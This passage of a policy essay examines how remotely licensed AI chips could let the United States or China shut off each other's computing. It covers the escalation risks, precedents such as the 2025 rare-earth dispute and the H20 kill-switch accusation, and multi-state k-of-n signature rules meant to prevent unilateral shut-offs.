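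Repeated extortion would also encourage the victim to escape. A leader paying 20 billion dollars a month would gain by spending anything up to 240 billion a year on chips without locks, or on breaking the locks it had. A laggard that understood this might keep its demands low so that the leader would continue to accept the locks. If it expected the leader to escape anyway, it would have no reason to limit its demands.

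## How switching off chips could escalate into a wider conflict

A government whose AI chips have been switched off could switch off the other side's chips in return, restrict exports, attack the other side's computers or use force. Its choice would depend on which services it had lost, what it thought the attacker was planning, and how much harm it could do by refusing licences of its own.

A shut-off would stop only AI accelerators. Ordinary servers would keep running bank accounts, telephone networks and power stations, except where these relied on an AI model. Large training runs would fail first. Services such as translation, programming assistants and fraud checks would shrink as licences expired, and the government would have to decide who got the remaining capacity.

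The victim would also have to work out the attacker's purpose. The attacker might want to get a better trade deal, gain a lead in the AI race, or slow the victim's intelligence analysis before a naval attack. These would look much the same on the first day. Negotiating makes sense in a trade dispute but could waste time if warships were on their way. The victim couldn't rely on the attacker's assurances, because a government planning a war would also claim to be bargaining.

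### Replies outside the chip domain

*Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) ranks hostile acts by severity. The least severe are diplomacy, economic sanctions, spying and cyber operations whose effects stay inside computers. Covert strikes, electronic warfare and shows of force rank higher, followed by blockades and invasions, with nuclear weapons at the top. Cyber operations with violent, strategic or overt effects have no settled place in the ranking. Switching off a country's AI chips would be strategic and overt but not violent, so the two governments might easily disagree about how serious it was. The attacker would probably compare it to an export ban, while the victim would probably compare it to a blockade.

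If one country switches off the other's chips, the most obviously proportionate reply is to do the same. A victim that can't, as Beijing probably couldn't at first, must either accept the loss or widen the dispute. A conflict over chips is therefore more likely to spread when one side has more power to switch off the other's.

Trade measures would be the mildest way to widen the conflict. China could restrict exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025, but the restrictions would take time to do damage and wouldn't restore any computing power.

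The victim could respond faster with a cyberattack if it had prepared one. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) disputes the common view that cyberspace is inherently escalatory, partly because hackers need time to gain access to a particular system and may lose it before they can use it. An unprepared government could hardly mount a serious cyberattack before its two-day licences ran out.

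Preparing for a cyberattack could itself lead to escalation. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines intrusions that lay the groundwork for later attacks, which the victim can hardly tell apart from spying. It reviews American and Chinese leaders' views and how their cyber forces operate, and concludes that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a crisis between the two countries can't be dismissed. A licensing authority would be a natural target for such an intrusion. Each government would want to know whether the other was about to stop signing licenses, but an intruder who could read the authority's plans might also be close to copying its signing key.

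Bombing the licensing authority wouldn't restart any chips. The victim could bomb the attacker's data centres to even out the losses, but for the United States or China, that would mean striking the homeland of a nuclear power. Governments have rarely used force in response to hacking. Israel did so in May 2019, when it bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit, but Hamas had far less power to hit back than the United States or China.

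### Entanglement

A limited shut-off is more dangerous if the same chips serve civilian and military users. Nuclear strategists call it entanglement when nuclear and non-nuclear forces share equipment, such as satellites and communication networks. An attack on that equipment may be meant only to affect a conventional war but look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three ways in which a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack. It might mistake spying for an attack. Malware aimed at a conventional military network might accidentally spread to a nuclear one. Or the state might blame its main opponent for a third party's operation.

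Acton adds that even a state that doesn't fear being disarmed could react dangerously. If the United States thought Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might assume Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear attack. In 2018, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. According to Acton, China has a more basic worry, because its analysts are acutely aware that hackers might get into its nuclear command system.

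With governed chips, the second of these mistakes could happen without faulty software, because a licence covers a chip regardless of the job it is doing. Suppose Washington refuses licences to a Chinese cloud company over a smuggling dispute. Washington doesn't know that some of the company's chips also sort satellite images for the Chinese armed forces, which now lose part of their view of the western Pacific. Chinese commanders move their mobile missiles out of their bases as a precaution. American satellites detect the movement, and Washington raises the alert level of its own nuclear forces. Each government has reacted sensibly to what it can see.

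Both countries' armed forces have ties to commercial technology companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud computing under contracts worth up to $9 billion, and in mid-2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages its companies to work for the armed forces. Contracts and policies like these don't show which military tasks run on AI accelerators in commercial data centres or which would fail without them, and a government would need to know both to judge how entangled its rival's commercial chips were with its armed forces.

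Schneider's article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains why a few data centres could matter so much. Military sensors have become so numerous and varied that losing any one does little damage. But their data increasingly flow to a small number of large processing centres, which use AI to analyse the data and serve both conventional and nuclear missions. She doubts that an attack on a centre's electricity or cooling would disable it for long, since it should have backups such as generators. A refusal to renew licences would be harder to get around, because the only backup is a stock of spare licences.

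Schneider considers false data more dangerous than missing data, because operators who discover false data in a system may stop trusting any of its output. A shut-off would be less harmful in this respect, since it would reduce the information commanders have without giving them false information.

In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa reject much of the worry about entanglement. They argue that "use it or lose it" is false logic, and that states have often used weapons suited to both nuclear and conventional missions without starting a nuclear war by accident. That history is reassuring about aircraft and missiles, but it includes no case of one nuclear power disabling another's shared computing. Their objection to "use it or lose it" applies well to chips, because a country that lost its AI accelerators could still launch its missiles and so wouldn't be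 forced to launch early. A shut-off seems much more likely to lead to alerts, dispersed missiles and naval clashes than to a nuclear strike.

### Would leaders use it instead of force, or as well?

A leader who can switch off a rival's chips can punish that rival without killing anyone. That could prevent a war if the leader would otherwise have ordered an airstrike, or start one if the leader would otherwise have done nothing. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, cyberattacks may seem less serious to both the attacker and the victim because they usually destroy less than other attacks. This makes leaders more likely to launch them but less likely to respond to them with violence.

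A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose leaders use force in 5 of every 100 crises, and 60% of those cases turn into wars, causing 3 wars. If leaders can also shut off chips, suppose they do so in 20 crises, and 10% of the shut-offs lead to war, causing 2 wars. If shut-offs replace every use of force, the total falls to 2 wars. If they replace only one, the other four still cause 2.4 wars on average, and the total rises to 4.4. In this example, the power to shut off chips reduces the number of wars only if it replaces at least four of the five uses of force.

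Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, think the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. In relatively peaceful times, they relieve pressure by giving leaders nonlethal options that look less threatening than weapons. In an acute crisis, they create more chances for provocation and mistakes, and the two sides can keep reacting to each other until leaders have few choices left. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* is more sceptical about using them to calm a crisis. It notes that no two nuclear-armed peers have ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and that academic research gives no grounds for confidence that they would be harmless.

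### Evidence from surveys

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how Americans would react to a cyberattack that did as much damage as a conventional attack, in an experiment they describe on Good Authority. Almost 1,100 American citizens, recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk, each read about a cyberattack, a conventional air attack or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure, with either mild or severe consequences. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one.

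Kreps and Schneider suggest that cyberattacks may provoke less anger because the culprit is harder to identify, the deaths come later, and there are no visible bombs or bullets. The first reason would hardly apply to a licence refusal, since the victim would know which authority had refused. The other two would apply, and a shut-off would probably cause far fewer deaths than the imagined attack, so public support for bombing should be lower than 42%. But the experiment asked ordinary Americans about a single event, and leaders in a crisis would also consider other things, including what the rival might do next.

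The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes war games followed by a smaller survey experiment with similar results. Its 800 participants also came from Mechanical Turk. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred a small diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted an escalatory, offensive response. In the war games, players representing Beijing's leaders tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically.

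This restraint might not last through a long shut-off. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in another survey experiment that Americans support responding to a cyberattack in kind, but become willing to go further as the economic damage and casualties increase. A shut-off does more economic damage every day as more licences expire, so a government could face growing public pressure to escalate even if the attacker did nothing new. A government that couldn't respond in kind would lack the option the public preferred.

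### Evidence from war games

War games can get closer to how a cabinet decides, because players argue for hours and must agree on a plan. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included students, academics, business people, soldiers and officials; 27% had government experience and 71% were American. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

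Schneider and colleagues randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had the weapon and also faced one, and a control group did neither.

None of the teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to if fear of losing their deterrent drove players to strike first. Many of their players said the weakness made them more cautious. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of those with both the weapon and the weakness. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is only about six teams and three teams, so the difference may be due to chance. The difference between teams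 with the cyber weapon and teams without it is more convincing.

Players' own vulnerability restrained them only while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable themselves used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that had it and were also vulnerable. In the second scenario, the shares were 82% and 92%, respectively. Many players said they used the weapon because it seemed less escalatory than other options, but they often combined it with something more violent. Of the 43 teams that wrote about destroying or disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 19 planned to use the cyber weapon together with conventional attacks.

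If the United States and China could each switch off the other's chips, both would be in the position of the teams that had both the cyber weapon and the weakness. The game suggests that each might hold back in a minor dispute but not when it expected a war. But the game probably exaggerates this danger. The cyber weapon was supposed to protect its users from a nuclear attack, whereas switching off a rival's chips would not stop its missiles. The weapon was also fairly covert and might soon have stopped working, so it was more like a secret flaw in a rival's chips than an open refusal to sign. The teams also had no live opponent to respond to their moves, so they never suffered retaliation.

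Another result may apply more directly. Some of the vulnerable teams authorized lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the decision, to make sure they could still retaliate. A government might likewise order its licensing authority in advance to stop signing licenses if it detected an attack, and a fault could then trigger the retaliation.

### When nobody meant to switch anything off

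Chips that depend on licences could stop because of an ordinary mistake, even if the government in charge of the licences wanted to deliver them. A licence server might crash, or one of its certificates might expire and leave it unable to deliver licences. A certificate is a digital document that proves a computer's identity to other computers and is valid only until a fixed date. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software cut off mobile data for millions of O2's customers in Britain for most of a day.

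Acton warns that in a crisis a state may blame an attacker for a failure caused by bad design or ageing parts, especially if its own operators would otherwise take the blame. A false warning of a missile attack is disproved when no missiles arrive, but waiting is less likely to expose a mistake about chips, because they really have stopped working, whatever the cause.

A government would be more likely to mistake an accidental fault for a deliberate act in a crisis than in calm times. Suppose server faults stop licences on one day in 500, a chance of 0.2% a day. In calm times, the government might put the chance of a deliberate refusal at 0.01% a day. If licences then stopped, the probability that the stoppage was deliberate would be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%. In a crisis, the government might raise its estimate of a deliberate refusal to 1% a day. With the server no less reliable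 than before, the probability would then be 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

Knowing which other countries had lost service could help Beijing tell an accident from a deliberate shutdown. If the American authority used the same server for chips in China, Japan and Germany, and all of them stopped, the cause would more likely be an accident. If only the Chinese chips stopped, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the shutdown was deliberate. Beijing would lose this clue if each country had its own server, because a fault could then stop the Chinese chips alone.

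Intruders could cause a stoppage too. A third country that would benefit from a quarrel between Washington and Beijing might break into a licensing authority and stop it from signing licenses. Investigators may need longer to identify an intruder than a government is willing to wait. Acton gives an example from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq and discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke said the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

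### Deciding before the cause is known

Imagine that every AI chip in China needs a new licence from an American authority every two days, and every AI chip in America needs one from a Chinese authority. The expiry dates are evenly spread. During a naval standoff near Taiwan, the American server that issues the licences breaks down.

| Hours after the fault | Chinese chips stopped | What Beijing can see | What is happening on the American side |
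|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Nothing unusual | A certificate expires, and the server can no longer deliver licences |
| 4 | 8% | Data centres report missing licences, and training runs have failed | Night staff suspect a network fault |
| 12 | 25% | Washington says it has a technical problem | Engineers still don't know the cause |
| 18 | 38% | Image analysis for the navy slows down while two American destroyers approach Taiwan | The destroyers are following a plan made weeks earlier |
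| 24 | 50% | Washington says it has found an expired certificate | Engineers are ready to install a new one |

China's leaders meet at hour 18. They can't check Washington's explanation, and American warships are getting closer. If they keep signing, China loses another 2% of its chips every hour while America loses none. They might put the chance that America is refusing deliberately at 83%, and they decide to stop signing too. Under the earlier illustrative values, 83% is high enough to justify that decision if retaliation is doubtful, but not if it is certain.

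By hour 24, about an eighth of America's chips have stopped. Washington can repair its server within minutes, but China's refusal to issue licences is certainly deliberate. If Washington starts issuing licences again, it gives up its only hold over China's chips for two days, with no promise that China will reciprocate. If it waits for Beijing to go first, the accidental shut-off becomes a deliberate one. Beijing has noticed that the Americans found their expired certificate only after their own chips began to fail, and may conclude that retaliation worked.

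With 90-day licences, the same fault would have stopped about 1% of China's chips by the time the engineers found it, and the leaders who met at hour 18 could have waited for the engineers' findings.

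## What past cases of remote shut-off and supply cut-off show

No government has yet stopped a rival's AI chips by refusing to renew their licences. The closest precedents are cases in which a government or company cut off something that foreigners depended on, or in which the foreigners suspected that it could. None involved an agreement between the two sides to install switches, and half a dozen cases are too few to establish a rule. But they do show what governments did when a rival could hurt them by withholding something, and in one case both sides had that power.

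### Rare earths against chips and software

In 2025 the United States and China each restricted exports that the other's industries needed. China's strongest position was in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The United States controlled the most advanced AI chips, many aircraft-engine parts and most chip-design software.

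The dispute was already under way when Trump took office. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recalls that China restricted exports of several critical minerals to America in December 2024, apparently in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider controls on chip technology. The main events of the following year were these:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
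|---|---|
| 2–4 April | Trump announces high tariffs, and Beijing requires export licences for seven rare earths |
| 12 May | In Geneva, both sides agree to cut their tariffs for 90 days |
| Late May | Washington halts exports of chip-design software and some engine parts to China |
| 9–10 June | Negotiators meet in London and agree to get both sides' goods moving again |
| Early July | Washington lifts the restrictions on software and engine parts |
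| 29 September | Washington extends its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones |
| 9 October | Beijing announces much wider controls on rare earths |
| 10 October | Trump threatens a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software |
| 30 October | Trump and Xi agree to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea |

Beijing's April measure required exporters to apply for licenses rather than banning exports, and officials were slow to grant them. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets. Washington thought Beijing had promised in Geneva to let the metals through, while Beijing could say that its officials were still processing applications. To Washington, a delayed license looked the same as a refused one, and it retaliated. A delay involving AI chips might also look like a refusal.

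The American reply also resembled a licence refusal. Chip-design programs generally check a licence file that expires, often after a year or more. Chinese companies couldn't buy new software and lost some technical support, but most could presumably keep using the programs they had. Washington ended the restriction after about five weeks, long before most of those licences would have run out.

The autumn measures reached further. One new Chinese rule, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), required foreign companies to get Beijing's approval before exporting certain goods containing Chinese rare earths, including chip and AI equipment made outside China. The rule applied when the rare earths made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), which also reports that Trump responded with threats.

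Much of this never took effect. Trump's tariff was to start on 1 November and Beijing's rule on foreign-made goods on 1 December, so the two governments had a few weeks to bargain. Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* (2025) reports that negotiators settled the main points in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October. China suspended its October controls in return for the United States suspending its blacklist rule.

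The deal covered more than that exchange. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) lists the terms the White House published. China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, drop its investigations of American chip companies, and buy American soybeans. Washington would cut a fentanyl-related tariff from 20% to 10% and abandon the threatened 100% tariff.

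### Whether dependence restrained them

Mutual dependence didn't stop either government from acting. Washington extended its blacklist in September even though it had seen in the spring how much trouble a rare earth shortage could cause. It may have considered the change a technical rule against evasion, but Beijing saw a measure that hit a great many Chinese companies at once.

Moving first didn't bring a lasting reward either. Washington moved first in the autumn and agreed within five weeks to suspend its rule. Beijing, which moved second, escaped a rule that was already in force by giving up controls that had mostly not started yet. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down, but it is hard to say how much they contributed because the deal also covered tariffs, soybeans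 and drugs.

Each side could still retaliate after the other had acted, because a software ban doesn't close a mine and a magnet shortage doesn't stop officials in Washington from refusing export licences. Acting first therefore brought little advantage. As far as the public record shows, both governments were retaliating or seeking better terms, not rushing to act before the other could. Both would also be able to retaliate after a chip shut-off if their signing keys were secure.

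However, the confrontation is a poor guide to fast shut-offs. Ford's factory stopped about a month after China introduced its licences, because manufacturers hold stocks and shipments take weeks to arrive. The October crisis lasted three weeks from Beijing's announcement to the summit. If chips had run on two-day licences and renewals had ended with the announcement, every chip would have stopped before the negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur.

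### A truce that needs renewing

Like a chip licence, the truce expires, and the restrictions return unless the governments extend it. China suspended six of its October notices until 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and separately suspended the older minerals ban until 27 November, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*.

On 23 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the trade truce with China, as ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported, but China's commerce ministry formalised it only on 9 November, the day before the truce would have lapsed. The new deadline is 10 January 2027.

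Washington also warned Beijing on 6 November that it must immediately deliver the rare earths and other critical minerals it had promised, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). A year earlier, the White House had said that China's general licences effectively ended the April controls. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements remain, so Beijing can still slow deliveries without announcing that it has left the truce.

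On 16 November Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to AI chips in foreign data centres. This tested the arrangement, which NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes as a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. China's Foreign Ministry said the restriction went against the two sides' common understandings and promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

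Eight days later, Beijing extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January. Its next trade measure, announced on 30 November, was a mild one that requires export licences for some advanced robots. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls it a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on robots. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* adds that finished two-legged humanoids appear to be broadly exempt, so the rules apply mainly to machines such as robot dogs.

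Beijing may have held back for fear of losing the truce. Stopping the minerals would have risked ending its tariff relief and bringing further technology controls. But Beijing may only have been waiting. The new American rule gives existing data centres ninety days to get licences, as ChinaTalk notes, so it won't take full effect until mid-February, after the truce expires. Trump and Xi were also due to meet again in Miami in December. Beijing could extend the suspension in November and still refuse to extend it again in January.

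### The H20 and a switch that nobody proved

The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then promised in July to allow them again. About two weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia because they suspected that the chip already had a remote shut-off switch.

The Cyberspace Administration of China said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. The regulators published no technical evidence. The suspicion had some basis in American politics, since members of Congress had proposed mandatory location checks and the White House was considering chip tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. But a proposal for future chips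 doesn't show that the H20 already had such features.

In its denial, Nvidia compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted communications. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since built optional software that locates its chips by measuring signal delays. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, telling senators that its Fleet Intelligence software helps detect smuggling. The accusation about tracking therefore became more plausible, but no comparable evidence of a remote shut-off has appeared.

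#### What China bought afterwards

Beijing effectively halted purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip around August 2025, according to press reports cited in TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He blamed American policy for the loss, and US export controls did keep Nvidia's better chips out of China.

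The H200 is a cleaner test because Washington was willing to sell it. Trump approved sales to selected Chinese customers in December 2025. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the chip, but none had received any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

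Beijing later loosened the ban a little. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* describes reports from July that total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, less than a tenth of the original orders. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them.

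An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so the chips left in a Hong Kong warehouse would have added about 13% to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress attributes to China.

#### Fear of a switch, or something else

The timing of China's turn away from American chips fits its suspicions about a switch, but other motives would have led to much the same policy. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that officials considered making buyers of the H200 also buy a quota of Chinese chips. A quota would help Chinese manufacturers without making the American chips any safer. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) mentions bargaining tactics as another possible motive, alongside security and industrial policy.

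Beijing also had good reason to avoid depending on American chips even if it believed Nvidia's denial. Washington had just shown with the H20 that it could stop the supply of new chips by changing an export rule. A hidden switch would add to the risk by threatening the chips China already had.

Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training AI models and Chinese chips for running them. This division could reflect fear of a remote shut-off, since it keeps the services people use every day on Chinese chips. It would also make sense without that fear, because Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them.

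Chinese companies seem to have worried much less than their government. An eight-card H200 server was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card. A company that buys a better chip gets the benefit, but much of the harm from giving Washington more leverage falls on the country as a whole. This may be why Beijing had to restrict purchases.

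The dispute can't show whether a switch would deter China, because nobody threatened to use one and Nvidia insisted that none existed. Beijing announced its broadest rare-earth controls about ten weeks after summoning Nvidia, so it had not become more cautious.

The H20 dispute points to a difficulty for American policy. Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). If Washington also wanted the power to switch those chips off, Beijing would have another reason not to buy them. Beijing might be more willing to accept chips that Washington could switch off if it could also switch off America's chips, but no case so far has tested that.

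### When a supplier can stop a machine or a service

Suppliers already have some power over equipment and services they have sold abroad. The best-known example in the chip industry is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable its machines at the chipmaker TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Neither company has publicly demonstrated such a switch, so it remains plausible but unproven.

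Unusually, that switch would disable a friendly customer's machines to keep an invader from using them. China might then have less to gain from capturing the factories, but using the switch would also hurt Taiwan and everyone who buys its chips. TSMC, which has no other supplier, has kept buying the machines, and it might want the switch to work in an invasion.

The American F-35 fighter shows that a supplier may not need an off switch. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman says the aircraft has none, but cites a former American defence official who explained that its maintenance, software updates and intelligence data flow through the United States. Washington could block them. The aircraft would then gradually become less useful rather than fail at once, as would AI chips whose owner could no longer get updates or spare parts.

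A supplier can stop an online service much faster. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. A few days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although Nayara said it had paid for them. Nayara couldn't retaliate in kind, so it went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, but by then Nayara had begun using an Indian email provider.

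Huawei needed years to replace its chips, much longer than the days Nayara needed to switch email providers. In August 2020 Washington used its control of American software and technology to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. According to a study that Kellerman quotes, this significantly disrupted the company's supplies. Huawei couldn't retaliate against American companies in the same way. It returned in 2023 with a phone whose main processor came from a Chinese factory. But it hadn't fully replaced its foreign suppliers, since analysts who took apart one of its AI accelerators in 2024 found a component made by TSMC.

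### How dependence ends

| Case | Could the target reply in kind? | Did the supplier use its power? | What followed | Dependence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, 2025 | No, but each side could withhold other goods | Yes, both did | A truce, extended in 2026 | Continued on both sides |
| H20 | No | No known shut-off | China restricted purchases | Reduced but not ended |
| ASML in Taiwan | No | No | TSMC kept buying | Continued |
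| F-35 | No | No known cut-off | European worries about sovereignty | Continued |
| Microsoft and Nayara | No, but it could sue | Yes | Service returned in about a week | Partly ended |
| Huawei, 2020 | No | Yes | Huawei turned to Chinese suppliers | Much reduced |

The cut-offs that ended quickly were those in which the target could harm the supplier in return, either by restricting another export or by going to court. Huawei could do neither, and the American restrictions on it remain. This fits the idea that the ability to retaliate protects a target even after the first strike. But the cases in the table are a biased sample, because they attracted attention when someone acted or raised an alarm. If two countries depended on each other and neither cut the other off for that reason, there would be no dispute to study.

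Replacing a supplier usually takes a country much longer than the supplier needs to cut it off. The European Union wants a fifth of the world's chip manufacturing by 2030, up from about 10%, but it is on course for only 11.7%, according to one estimate that Kellerman cites. The supplier can still do damage while the target looks for alternatives, but its power fades as the target finds them.

Investors seem to expect American restrictions to speed this up. After Washington announced its November 2026 rule, shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6% at their lowest, while shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. These were one-day movements, but they make sense if Chinese developers lose computing power at first and Chinese chipmakers gain customers.

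The United States is trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. On 17 November Trump said the country would have everything it needed in ten months. If Beijing believed him, it had less than a year left to use its strongest form of pressure, and so had a reason to use it soon. Instead, a week later, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Beijing may have doubted the forecast, since new mines and refineries usually take years to build, or it may have preferred two more months of the truce because it could still carry out its threat in January.

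## Signature rules that leave no single state able to switch chips off

In each of these cases, one government or company could cut off its customers without anyone else's consent. The designers of a governed chip could prevent that by requiring signatures from several states. Under a k-of-n rule, the chip accepts a licence or firmware update once any k of the n approving states or blocs have signed it.

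*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on chips that enforce rules, suggested firmware that several parties would sign and regularly renew. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking the signatures. The chip stores a list of the approvers' public keys. For each update, it skips signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each approver at most once, and accepts the update once it finds the required number of valid signatures, k. Each approver keeps its own signing key, so the states don't have to agree on who should guard a shared key.

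The same rule determines how many states it takes to stop a chip. If a chip needs signatures from k of n approvers to keep running, it stops when n − k + 1 of them refuse. With five approvers and three required signatures, it takes three refusals to stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie say that n − k votes can block an update, which is one too few. Under a two-of-three rule, their formula would give each state a veto, but the other two can sign without it.

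If n states can sign and a chip needs k signatures to keep running, then n − k + 1 refusals stop it. Lowering k makes a shut-off harder, but it also lets a smaller group of states approve whatever they like for their own chips.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures needed (k) | Refusals that stop a chip (n − k + 1) | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Approve anything for its own chips |
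| 2 | 2 | 1 | Stop the other state's chips |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Approve anything for its own chips |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Stop the other states' chips |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central authority that would renew or deny each chip's computing allowance. This is a one-of-one rule, since each chip would require only the authority's signature. Member states could share power by voting inside the authority, but the chip couldn't check their votes, so anyone who controlled the authority's signing key could stop chips without a vote.

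### The two-state dilemma

Two approvers can require one signature or both.

If a chip can run with a licence from any one of several major states, all of those states have to agree before anybody's chips stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest licences of this kind to prevent abuse. The United States couldn't switch off Chinese chips, because China could license them itself. The two countries could still refuse to license chips that neither wanted running, such as those stolen by a criminal group, but they couldn't hold each other to a treaty. If the same rule applied to firmware, China could sign an update that allowed a forbidden training run in its own data centres, and the United States could do the same. The signature check would bind companies and smaller countries, but not the United States or China.

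If both states must sign, neither can exempt itself, but each can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Each can then threaten the other's computing power again.

To prevent any state from approving or blocking an action alone, a rule must require at least two signatures and at most n − 1, where n is the number of approvers. Two approvers cannot meet both conditions, so the group needs at least three.

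### What a third approver changes

If the European Union became the third approver and any two signatures were enough, China and the EU could keep Chinese chips running even if the United States refused to license them. China would still need the United States or the EU to agree before it could lift a limit on its own training runs.

The two-of-three rule would also prevent many accidental shutdowns. If each approver independently missed 1% of its deadlines because of a fault, chips that needed signatures from both of two approvers would go without a licence about 2% of the time. Chips that needed any two of three signatures would go without one about 0.03% of the time. An expired certificate on an American server, like the one in the imagined naval standoff, would not shut down any chips as long as the other two approvers kept signing.

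If each licence needs two of three signatures, no state can switch off another's chips alone, but two can combine against the third. If Brussels joined Washington in refusing licences for Chinese chips, Beijing's signature would not be enough to keep them running. American and European chips would still work, since Washington and Brussels could license each other's. Beijing could not stop those chips in return, though it could if every licence needed all three signatures.

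Aarne and Petrie think political disagreements, or the wish to force a leading AI state to share its technology, might motivate such a coalition. They add that states might still accept the risk if they were unsure enough about which of them a coalition would target, but the United States and China can probably guess the target. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto of their own, and China would have particular reason to insist if the third approver were an American ally. A neutral third approver would be more acceptable, but both powers would court or threaten it in every crisis, because its choice would decide whether either could stop the other's chips.

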